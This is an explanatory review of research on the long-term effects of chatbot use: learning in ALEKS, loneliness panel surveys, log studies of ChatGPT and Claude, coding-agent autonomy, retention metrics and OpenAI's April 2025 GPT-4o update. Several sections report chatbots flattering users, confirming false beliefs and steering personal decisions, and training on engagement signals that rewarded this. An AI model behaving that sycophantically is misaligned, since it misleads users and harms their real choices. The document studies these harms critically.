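Trials of a few weeks cannot show what happens when students use AI freely for years. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of these longer-term effects in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require the student to move points and lines on the screen. After ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems over eleven quarters. In supervised placement tests, the time they spent answering the two kinds of problem did not diverge.

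To measure what students knew, the team used randomly assigned questions from supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously got 60% of such questions right, that would mean:

odds before = 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5

odds after = 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125

share correct after = 1.125 ÷ 2.125 ≈ 53%

In this example, the wide 95% interval would put the later share between 46% and just under 60%. On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%.

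Rismanchian and colleagues consider this reversal hard to explain without AI. The reversal is strong evidence that students used AI on the unsupervised tests, but it does not fully establish why supervised scores fell. For example, if students had become weaker readers, they would do worse on supervised word problems, while AI would hide the weakness on the unsupervised ones. The records also do not show which students used a chatbot.

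### Learning less, losing a skill and choosing not to practise

People often cite all these studies as evidence that AI erodes skills, but most of them concern people who were learning something for the first time. An unaided test at the end cannot distinguish slower learning from the loss of an existing skill, as two invented cases show:

| Case | Everyone's score at the start | Final score after using AI | Final score in the control group |
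|---|---|---|---|
| Learned less | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Lost a skill | 60 | 50 | 60 |

The final gap is ten points in both rows. Shen and Tamkin's programmers belong in the first row because they were new to Trio and had no skill with it to lose. The ALEKS records can't be used to tell the two cases apart, because the students differ from one year to the next.

To detect a loss of skill, researchers need to recruit people who already have the skill and test them without AI before they start using it. They could then randomly assign some to work with AI for several months and others to work without it, and test everyone again. None of the language-model studies above did this. Zhao and colleagues kept people off AI for two weeks but did not test their skills.

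The best-known evidence of skill loss concerns software that helps doctors find growths during a colonoscopy, not a language model. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the study and the objections to it. After clinics introduced the software, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. But only 19 doctors took part, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had lost skill. The study was also observational, with no randomly assigned group of doctors who continued to work without the software.

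A lower unaided score may also reflect a reasonable choice to stop practising. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported that when they used AI, they read less documentation, learned fewer programming languages or learned them more superficially, and put more effort into designing software and directing AI agents. Such a programmer might do worse on a syntax test without having lost any skill they need. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly for this reason, and tested the debugging, code reading and concepts that people need to check a model's work.

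Two further tests, which none of the trials above included, would help separate a harmless decline from a harmful one. Researchers could give people a short refresher and measure how fast the skill returns. They could also give people the model back, plant faults in its output and count the faults people catch. If people with lower unaided scores catch as many faults as others, the skill they lost may not matter for that work. The later quality of code written with AI would provide a further check.

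Even then, a choice is reasonable only if people know what they are giving up. The Turkish students with GPT Base didn't realise they had learned less, and a student who has never mastered fractions can't easily judge whether they will need them.

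## Surveys and usage logs that follow people over months

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided who used a chatbot and for how long. Outside experiments, people decide for themselves, and some use one for years. Researchers can follow them through panel surveys, in which the same people answer the same questions several times, or through the conversation logs that companies keep. Both methods can cover longer periods and heavier use than the month-long trials. But it is harder to establish what the chatbot caused, because people who choose to talk to one every evening differ from people who don't.

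### A year-long survey in four countries

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the 2,149 participants lived in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia and could answer up to four surveys, four months apart. Each survey asked how often they had recently used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. In each survey, 26–30% had done so.

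A single survey could show only that lonely people use chatbots more. Repeated surveys let researchers check which comes first. They usually fit two equations, together called a cross-lagged panel model:

isolation now = a × isolation at the last survey + b × chatbot use at the last survey

chatbot use now = c × chatbot use at the last survey + d × isolation at the last survey

Both *b* and *d* can be positive at once. A positive *b* means that among people who were equally isolated at the last survey, those who used chatbots more are now more isolated. A positive *d* means that among people who used chatbots equally, the more isolated ones now use them more.

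Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt over the past four months, and with a broader measure of social connection.

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation, one question | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection, broader measure | Yes | No significant effect |

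Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is part of a person's stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change. Feelings of isolation shift more easily. If so, the broader measure might take several years to show an effect.

Alternatively, the heavier users may already have been lonelier at the start. As in the MIT and OpenAI trial, adjusting for an imprecise measure of loneliness may not fully remove such a difference, and a single question is likely to be especially imprecise. The broader measure should be less affected, and with that measure the effect of chatbot use was not significant. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. A new panel study with its main measure specified in advance would be a better test.

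The effects were also small. Folk told 404 Media that they were about the same size in both directions, and advised against calling the pattern a spiral because other changes in people's lives could raise both loneliness and chatbot use. A strong spiral would probably have raised average use over the year, but average use did not change significantly. The surveys asked about some life changes that might explain the pattern, including moving house, breakups and becoming a parent. People felt less connected after a breakup but did not use chatbots more. The surveys could not cover every such change, and only 979 people answered all four.

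Lasting differences between people can also create misleading correlations. A shy person may always be lonelier than average and always use chatbots more, without either affecting the other. Researchers can reduce this problem with a random-intercept model, which compares each person with their own average to test whether people become more isolated than usual after using chatbots more than usual. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied this model to 1,923 older Dutch adults surveyed four times between 2011 and 2022. More social use of the internet predicted slightly less loneliness later, and loneliness did not predict internet use.

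A random-intercept model needs a lot of data. In a three-wave survey of students, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, the model did not converge, which means the software could not find stable estimates. In a simpler model, feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness at the next survey, but also more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

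### A year with Character.AI

The order of measurements matters even in a year-long study. *Living with AI Companions* found that people who used Character.AI intensively at the first survey tended to do so at the second. Those who used it more at the second survey also had lower well-being at that time, even after the researchers adjusted for their well-being a year earlier. The researchers interpret these results as support for a path from early use through sustained use to lower well-being.

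The last step of that path links later use to well-being, and both were measured in the same survey. Someone whose life got worse during the year may have turned to the chatbot for comfort, in which case low well-being caused the heavy use. Early use had no detectable direct link to well-being a year later once the model included later use. The indirect link through later use was weak, with one standard deviation more intensive use at the start associated with 0.03 standard deviations lower well-being.

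The team proposes that chatbot use reduces the time people spend with others. Heavier users spent less time with others in person, but the researchers measured that time only in the second survey, so they cannot show that it had fallen. They would need at least three surveys to establish the order in which chatbot use, time with others and well-being changed.

Most of the dropout occurred because nearly 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the website through which the team had recruited them. But the most intensive users were also less likely to return, other things being equal, and people with low well-being were more likely to return. The study therefore lost many of the people in whom a harmful effect would be easiest to see.

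### How OpenAI followed heavy voice users

Company logs record what people did, so researchers need not rely on users' memories. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran about 36 million automatic classifications on more than 3 million conversations. Each classifier was a language model given a written question, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers first checked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence or self-esteem issues. When one detected such signs, narrower classifiers checked for details such as expressions of affection.

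The software stored only these labels, linked to an internal user number, and nobody read the conversations. This is privacy-preserving log analysis, in which researchers work with labels, counts or summaries instead of the text. It lets a company study intimate conversations on a large scale, but the researchers cannot read the conversation behind a puzzling result.

Phang and colleagues focused on ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which they expected to encourage emotional use. They repeatedly selected the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages on a given day and followed them for the rest of the study. The team analysed three months of conversations from the roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English. Most classifiers rarely or never gave a positive result for most of these users. Positive results were common among the top tenth of users, and a few people had them in more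 than half of their conversations.

To measure change, the team calculated the share of each person's conversations that a classifier flagged each day, then fitted a straight line to the daily figures. If the share rose from 10% to 40% over 60 days, the slope would be half a percentage point a day. For most users the share stayed flat or fell, but for a small group it rose. The team could not tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or events in these people's lives caused the rise.

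The way the team chose heavy users may have made declines more likely. People entered the group on an unusually busy day, perhaps during a difficult week, and many would have calmed down afterwards regardless of what ChatGPT did. Following people from the day they opened an account would avoid this problem.

The logs would also have been misleading about voice. In a separate sample of nearly 400,000 ordinary conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3–10 times as often as text. But in the 981-person trial, which randomly assigned participants to voice or text, the team found no clear evidence that voice users expressed more emotion. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

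The team also received 4,076 responses to a short survey. Answering was optional, and the survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website, although voice mode had at first been available only on phones. For about 400 people, the researchers could compare the answers with classifier results. People who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations flagged for affection and for seeking support. This suggests that the classifiers detect something real, but the survey ran only once, so it could not show whether these people became better or worse off.

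### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used logs to look for conversations that people might come to regret. They call people disempowered if their beliefs about reality are wrong, if their value judgements are not really their own, or if their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. It distinguished three kinds, which the question about leaving a job can illustrate:

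| Kind of potential | Definition | How it might arise in the job question |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The conversation could give the user false beliefs | Claude confirms, without evidence, that the manager is plotting against the user |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to Claude | The user asks whether it is wrong to abandon a team and simply accepts the verdict |
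| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values | Claude decides that the user should resign and writes the letter, which the user sends unchanged |

The team analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the severity of each kind in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Software then grouped similar cases and summarised each group, so researchers could see patterns without reading individual chats.

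Among the severe cases, reality distortion potential was the most common kind, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In most of these, Claude agreed too readily with what the user already believed. At a rate of 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds were rarer but still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

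The risk was much higher for personal subjects. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Sycophancy was similarly concentrated in Anthropic's study of personal guidance. The company reports sycophantic behaviour in 25% of guidance conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, in a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026).

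These rates depend on the classifiers' accuracy. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. On a four-level scale, however, that counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match, so the check reveals little about the severe cases alone. Small errors also matter a great deal when the thing counted is rare:

conversations rated severe: 1,500,000 × 0.076% = 1,140

false alarms, if the model wrongly rates one conversation in 2,000 as severe: 1,500,000 ÷ 2,000 = 750

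In this invented example, about two-thirds of the cases labeled severe would be mistakes. The method could also miss severe cases, because the first model discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have passed to the second. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

### When users regret what they did

The team found signs that the harm had happened in some conversations. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of them. Most still held those beliefs. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then came back and told Claude it had not sounded like them.

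These counts are probably too low, because the team examined each conversation separately. The analysis would miss someone who resigned on Claude's advice and regretted it six months later, unless they returned to the same conversation and said so.

The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds had an above-average share of thumbs up. The share was well below average in conversations with signs that users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. It was still above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they hadn't noticed.

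The low ratings after regret are partly a result of the method, since the team often identified these cases by the regret. The high ratings for the other conversations are more informative, but they do not show that users would have rejected a more careful answer, because each person rated a whole conversation and saw no alternative. Still, we would expect this pattern if people give high immediate ratings to some advice they later regret. Asking the same users to rate the same conversations again a few months later would test this directly.

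Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others, so the team could look for a trend. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose but stayed below 10%, with a sharp increase around June 2025. More people were asking about risky subjects, but the share also rose within those subjects. The sharp increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise continued over several months, so the new models cannot fully explain it.

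Changes in who leaves ratings might explain some of it. Suppose that 1,000 people rate a conversation in one month, 400 of them to complain about simple mistakes, and that 50 of the 1,000 conversations have disempowerment potential. A better model then halves the number of mistakes, and 200 of the complainers no longer bother to rate:

before: 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%

after: 50 ÷ 800 = 6.25%

The share of worrying conversations rises by a quarter although their number stays the same. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that users may have become more willing to discuss their problems with Claude. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow a fixed group of users or have each new model answer the same set of old prompts.

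### Measuring how much people hand over to coding agents

Reliance on personal advice is hard to see in a log because people act on the advice elsewhere. Reliance is easier to observe with a coding agent, a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands for the user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions.

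New users did this in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced end of the scale is roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in. Anthropic infers that people move from checking each step to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people also interrupt more on complex tasks, which experienced users may attempt more often. The interruption rate also does not show whether users caught the errors that mattered.

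Nor does a rise with experience prove that individual users changed. Suppose that 100 people start using the agent, that 20 of them always approve automatically and that the other 80 never do. All 20 stay, but only 30 of the 80 do:

share approving automatically at the start: 20 ÷ 100 = 20%

share among those who stay: 20 ÷ 50 = 40%

The share doubles although nobody has changed their habits. To rule this out, analysts should compare the early and late sessions of the same people.

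Product changes can also make such a measure useless. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced manual approval with an automated safety check as the default on several plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Sessions without manual approval therefore no longer show that a user chose to trust the agent. Manual approval was already weak evidence of careful checking, since users had approved 97% of requests.

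Users who hand over more work have not necessarily lost skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and used a model to rate how well each user understood the task. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert. Sessions with more knowledgeable users also succeeded more often. Passing tests or saved code confirmed success in 15% of novice sessions and 28–33% of sessions at intermediate level or above. But the ratings apply to single sessions, so they cannot show whether the same people gain or lose expertise over time. Anthropic also could not observe whether anyone later used the code or threw it away.

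### Checking the companies' figures

OpenAI and Anthropic both hold the conversations their findings are based on. Phang et al. and Sharma et al. published the instructions for their classifiers, so others can apply them to conversations they collect. But outsiders cannot check the original counts, and their own samples may contain very different users.

In 2026 Anthropic began a pilot that gives outsiders a larger role in studying Claude conversations. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each chose questions to ask about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic's system analysed the conversations on the company's own computers and released only aggregate results. Letting outsiders choose the questions makes it harder for a company to study only convenient ones, but the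 outside groups still depend on its system to label conversations correctly.

To learn how users' lives turned out, outside researchers would need both access to the logs and users' consent to link them to repeated surveys about work, health and relationships. OpenAI's comparison of logs and survey answers for about 400 people shows that this is technically possible. If researchers invited people when they first signed up and repeated the survey for a year, they could see whether changes in use came before changes in well-being.

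## Return visits as a measure of success, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Year-long surveys lose many of their participants. Companies can follow people over time more easily because their servers already record who comes back. They use these records to compute retention, which many treat as a sign that a product is useful. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had done well on this measure, then withdrew it within days.

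### How companies compute retention

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how Chai Research, a company with an app for talking to artificial characters, measures retention. Day-30 retention is the share of users who talk to the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation:

day-30 retention = users active on day 30 ÷ users who started 30 days earlier

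If 1,000 people start using a chatbot on 1 March and 400 of them use it on 31 March, day-30 retention is 40%. Someone who used it on 30 March and 1 April but not on 31 March counts as lost, although a count of everyone who returned that week would include them. Companies also track daily active users, the number of people who use a product on a given day. That number includes newcomers, so it can rise after an advertising campaign even if fewer existing users return.

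To compare two chatbots, Chai divides new users into two groups of at least 10,000 and records who logs in each day for 30 days. If about 40% of users return, groups of that size are large enough to reliably detect a difference of about two percentage points. Each group must keep the same chatbot for the whole month, which makes the measure slow and expensive, so *Unveiling the Impact of Multi-Modal Interactions on User Engagement* (2024) uses next-day retention instead. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) that online platforms typically test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A company that cares about day-30 retention may therefore base its decision on return visits in the first few days.

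Even so, retention covers more of a user's experience than a thumbs up, which records a reaction to one reply from someone who chose to click. Retention includes every user, and *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes it as feedback on many interactions over time. A user who later discovers that an answer was wrong can stop coming back. Longer-term measures have also led companies to better decisions. In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks alone and began to count how long people watched. Cunningham and colleagues report that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run.

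A return visit is hard to credit to any particular reply. A person who returns on day 30 may have read 200 replies by then. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty with recommendations, where return visits are sparse, arrive late and depend only partly on any one recommendation. An A/B test avoids this problem by comparing whole versions of a model, but it doesn't show why one version brings more people back.

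### Three users and one retention figure

People can return to a chatbot that harms them and leave one that has helped them, as three invented users show:

| User | What happened | Back on day 30? | Better off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | Translates letters from suppliers with it, and the translations are good | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Talks to it every night, sleeps less and feels uneasy without it | Yes | No |
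| Carla | Used it to contest a parking fine, and won | No | Yes |

Two of the three came back and two are better off, but retention matches the outcome only for Amira. If an update made the chatbot end every reply with an invitation to keep talking, and Carla started chatting at night too, retention would rise to 100%, although nobody would be better off than before.

### How OpenAI came to release the update

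Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation of the update. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them that in early 2023 the company began tracking how often people used the product. Some colleagues objected, asking why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

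The April update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately and found beneficial. They involved user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The total depends on the weights:

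| Weight on main signal / thumbs | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

At the first setting, training favours candour. At the second, it favours flattery, although neither signal has changed.

*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI used other feedback besides thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. ChatGPT also asked users to choose between two replies, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare the replies of two models. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose, an increase that one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump".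 Some employees had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

Engineers built many candidates for the April update and put the few with the best intelligence and safety scores into an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back daily when using it.

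The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that some testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off" but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The company also had no sycophancy test among its release checks, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI weighed the good metrics against the testers' unease and released the model.

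OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. One asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

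That previous version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. If OpenAI had gone back further, it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding, so a flattering model remained the default for hundreds of millions of people.

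### What a longer test would have caught

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. Users noticed the flattery within two days, so the A/B test did not need to run longer to expose it, though OpenAI's explanation suggests otherwise. OpenAI needed to check for flattery directly, and a grader looking for unearned praise in responses to a few hundred prompts might have found it in an afternoon.

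A longer test that tracked only preferences and return visits might still have favoured HH. Its lead could have shrunk as the novelty wore off, as it did for the warm versions in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, or reversed, as the effect of Facebook's weaker clickbait filters did. But people had used GG for about a month, and OpenAI still considered it good enough to bring back. This is only weak evidence against either outcome, because there was no controlled comparison over that month. The people who complained publicly about HH may also have differed from the average user, who may have kept preferring it.

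Extra time would have been most useful for detecting changes in users, such as growing dependence or less contact with friends. OpenAI would have had to measure these separately. After it released GPT-5 in August 2025, the company estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A trial would need about 16,000 people in each group to detect a doubling of that rate. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so it could easily have run a trial of that size.

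On 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early. These volunteers may resemble the outspoken users who disliked HH, in which case their criticism would be useful but would not represent users in general. The company also promised better A/B tests but did not say whether they would run longer.

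### Return visits after the rollback

Three months later, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about clicks and time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. But the company still tracked how many people came back each day, week or month, as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful. It was also improving its measures of long-term, real-world usefulness, but did not describe them.

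Measuring return visits instead of time spent removes a company's incentive to prolong conversations, but not its incentive to create a daily habit. The right frequency also depends on the task. One of OpenAI's examples is a person who wants to understand laboratory results. If the explanation is good, that person may have no reason to return for months.

In October 2025, Turley told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI could reach such a goal without a single new customer. If the average user opens ChatGPT on 10 days a month, half a day more is enough:

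10.5 ÷ 10 = 1.05

That half day could come from Amira finding a second use for the chatbot or from Ben giving up another evening, and both count as success under the target.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that ChatGPT missed a separate target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. In a December memo, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The Journal report in Low describes this as more of the kind of feedback that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI told the newspaper that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Eight American states later sued the company, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints cite sycophancy as a way to raise engagement and build dependency.

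### What the protests over GPT-4o reveal

OpenAI removed GPT-4o twice, and the reactions showed how strongly some people wanted to return to it. In August 2025, it first replaced the model with GPT-5 without warning. Some users had relied on GPT-4o for work, and others felt they had lost a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who credited GPT-4o with help through anxiety and depression. Altman said users seemed more attached to the model than people had been to earlier technologies, and within days he promised to bring it back for paying customers.

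Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from that week. Over 33% of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion, the Free Press Journal reports. People who post about losing a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users, so these percentages do not apply to GPT-4o's users in general.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second and last time on 13 February 2026. It had announced the removal on 29 January, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The New York Times's figure of hundreds of millions of daily users would imply several times as many. The percentage also understates how popular the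 model was among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision to retire the model a "calculated breach of trust". Some users tried to build their own copies of it.

The protests are evidence that these users were attached to GPT-4o, but people can be attached to a chatbot whether or not it is good for them. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help socially isolated users practise social skills, and that some might grieve for it as they would for a friend. A user who grieves for a chatbot could also have benefited from it.

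OpenAI could have learned more from the retirement by randomly choosing which users lost the model in February and which in April, then surveying both groups in March. If the users without it were lonelier, that would suggest it had been helping them, although some of the loneliness might be short-lived grief. If they were seeing friends more often, that would suggest the opposite.

### Separating usefulness from habit

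The case for retention is that people do not keep returning for months to something useless. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. The team, at Meta, assumes that each visit makes another more likely in two ways. A visit can leave an impulse to return, which fades quickly, and a memory of the product being useful, which fades slowly. With invented rates of fading, the pull of a single visit after *t* days might be:

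pull = impulse ÷ 2^t + usefulness ÷ 2^(t/10)

Suppose the impulse starts at 8 and usefulness at 2. On the first day, impulse makes up four-fifths of the pull. After ten days, impulse has shrunk to about 0.008 while usefulness has fallen only to 1, so nearly all the remaining pull comes from usefulness. The team proved that, under certain conditions, software can separate the two using the timing of people's visits. It tested the method only on simulated data.

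Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out long-term addiction. Ben's need for the chatbot may fade as slowly as Amira's appreciation of it, and the method would then count his dependence as usefulness.

An earlier paper, *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), models users whose impulses keep them consuming one item after another, while a more deliberate process decides whether the product is worth their time. In this model, a company that maximises use can make the product steadily less worthwhile until people quit altogether. Retention shows the harm only after a user has left, and may never show it if the user cannot bring themselves to quit.

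*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* summarises the objection to using retention as a measure of success: people may also return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. Habit alone doesn't prove harm, since Amira has a habit too. It is difficult to find out whether people use the chatbot more than they would like, a question close to the distinction between liking and wanting.

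*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that tested whether social media use is partly habit. About 2,000 American adults took part, and their phones recorded their use. The researchers paid some of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks, and their use fell by 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which shows that part of their earlier use had been habit.

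Other participants could set daily time limits on their own apps, with no reward for doing so. Of these, 89% set limits, and the group's use fell by 16%. On average, they would have paid $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. People content with how much they use an app have little reason to pay to limit it. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to both results and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use. These problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

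These percentages may not apply to chatbots, but the methods would. They should give different results for the three invented users:

| Measurement | Amira | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask how much they would like to use it | As much as now | Less than now | Only when she needs it |
| Offer an optional daily limit | Ignores it | Sets one | Has no use for it |
| Pay them to stop for three weeks | Her work suffers, and she returns | He sleeps better and uses it less afterwards | Nothing changes |
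| Ask later whether it solved their problem | Yes | No | Yes |

The paid break is practical, since Zhao and colleagues have already paid people to stop using AI assistants and checked that they did. The last question matters most for Carla, and a company can ask it only by contacting people who have stopped using the product, because surveys inside the chatbot don't reach them.

General well-being is a less practical measure for routine A/B tests. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to how platforms rank content usually shift such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. In a survey of 100,000 people, Facebook found no difference in well-being between users who had received a major ranking change and those who had gone six months without it. Narrower questions, such as whether a user slept less or got the refund they wanted, are more likely to reveal a difference between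 two versions of a chatbot.

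## Incident reports and monitoring after release

Surveys and A/B tests detect only the effects that researchers thought to measure. People learn of other harms when somebody complains, sues or contacts a journalist. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any person had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call these emails one of the first signs of trouble. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

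### How a harm becomes a recorded incident

For a harm to be recorded, someone must notice it, connect it to the model and report it, and an organisation must then accept and classify the report. The example of a person who resigned on a chatbot's advice shows how cases drop out at every step.

A person who resigns after consulting a chatbot may not see the resignation as a mistake, or may see it only a year later. Sharma and colleagues saw some Claude users adopt false beliefs, and most of those users still held them. Even someone who regrets resigning may blame the job market or a former manager instead of the chatbot.

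People who do blame the chatbot may not know where to complain. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports views gathered for NIST, the US standards agency, at three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Some participants were unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a security flaw. Participants also said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A bad career decision rarely makes the news, and whoever receives a complaint about one may decide that it is not an incident.

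With invented figures, the losses multiply like this:

10,000 people harmed × 30% who notice × 20% who connect it to the chatbot × 5% who report it × 50% of reports accepted = 15 recorded incidents

If a chatbot harms 300 people in a given period and 5% of them report it, the count of reports is 15. If a newspaper article then raises the share who report to 20%, the count rises to 60, although the chatbot harms no more people than before.

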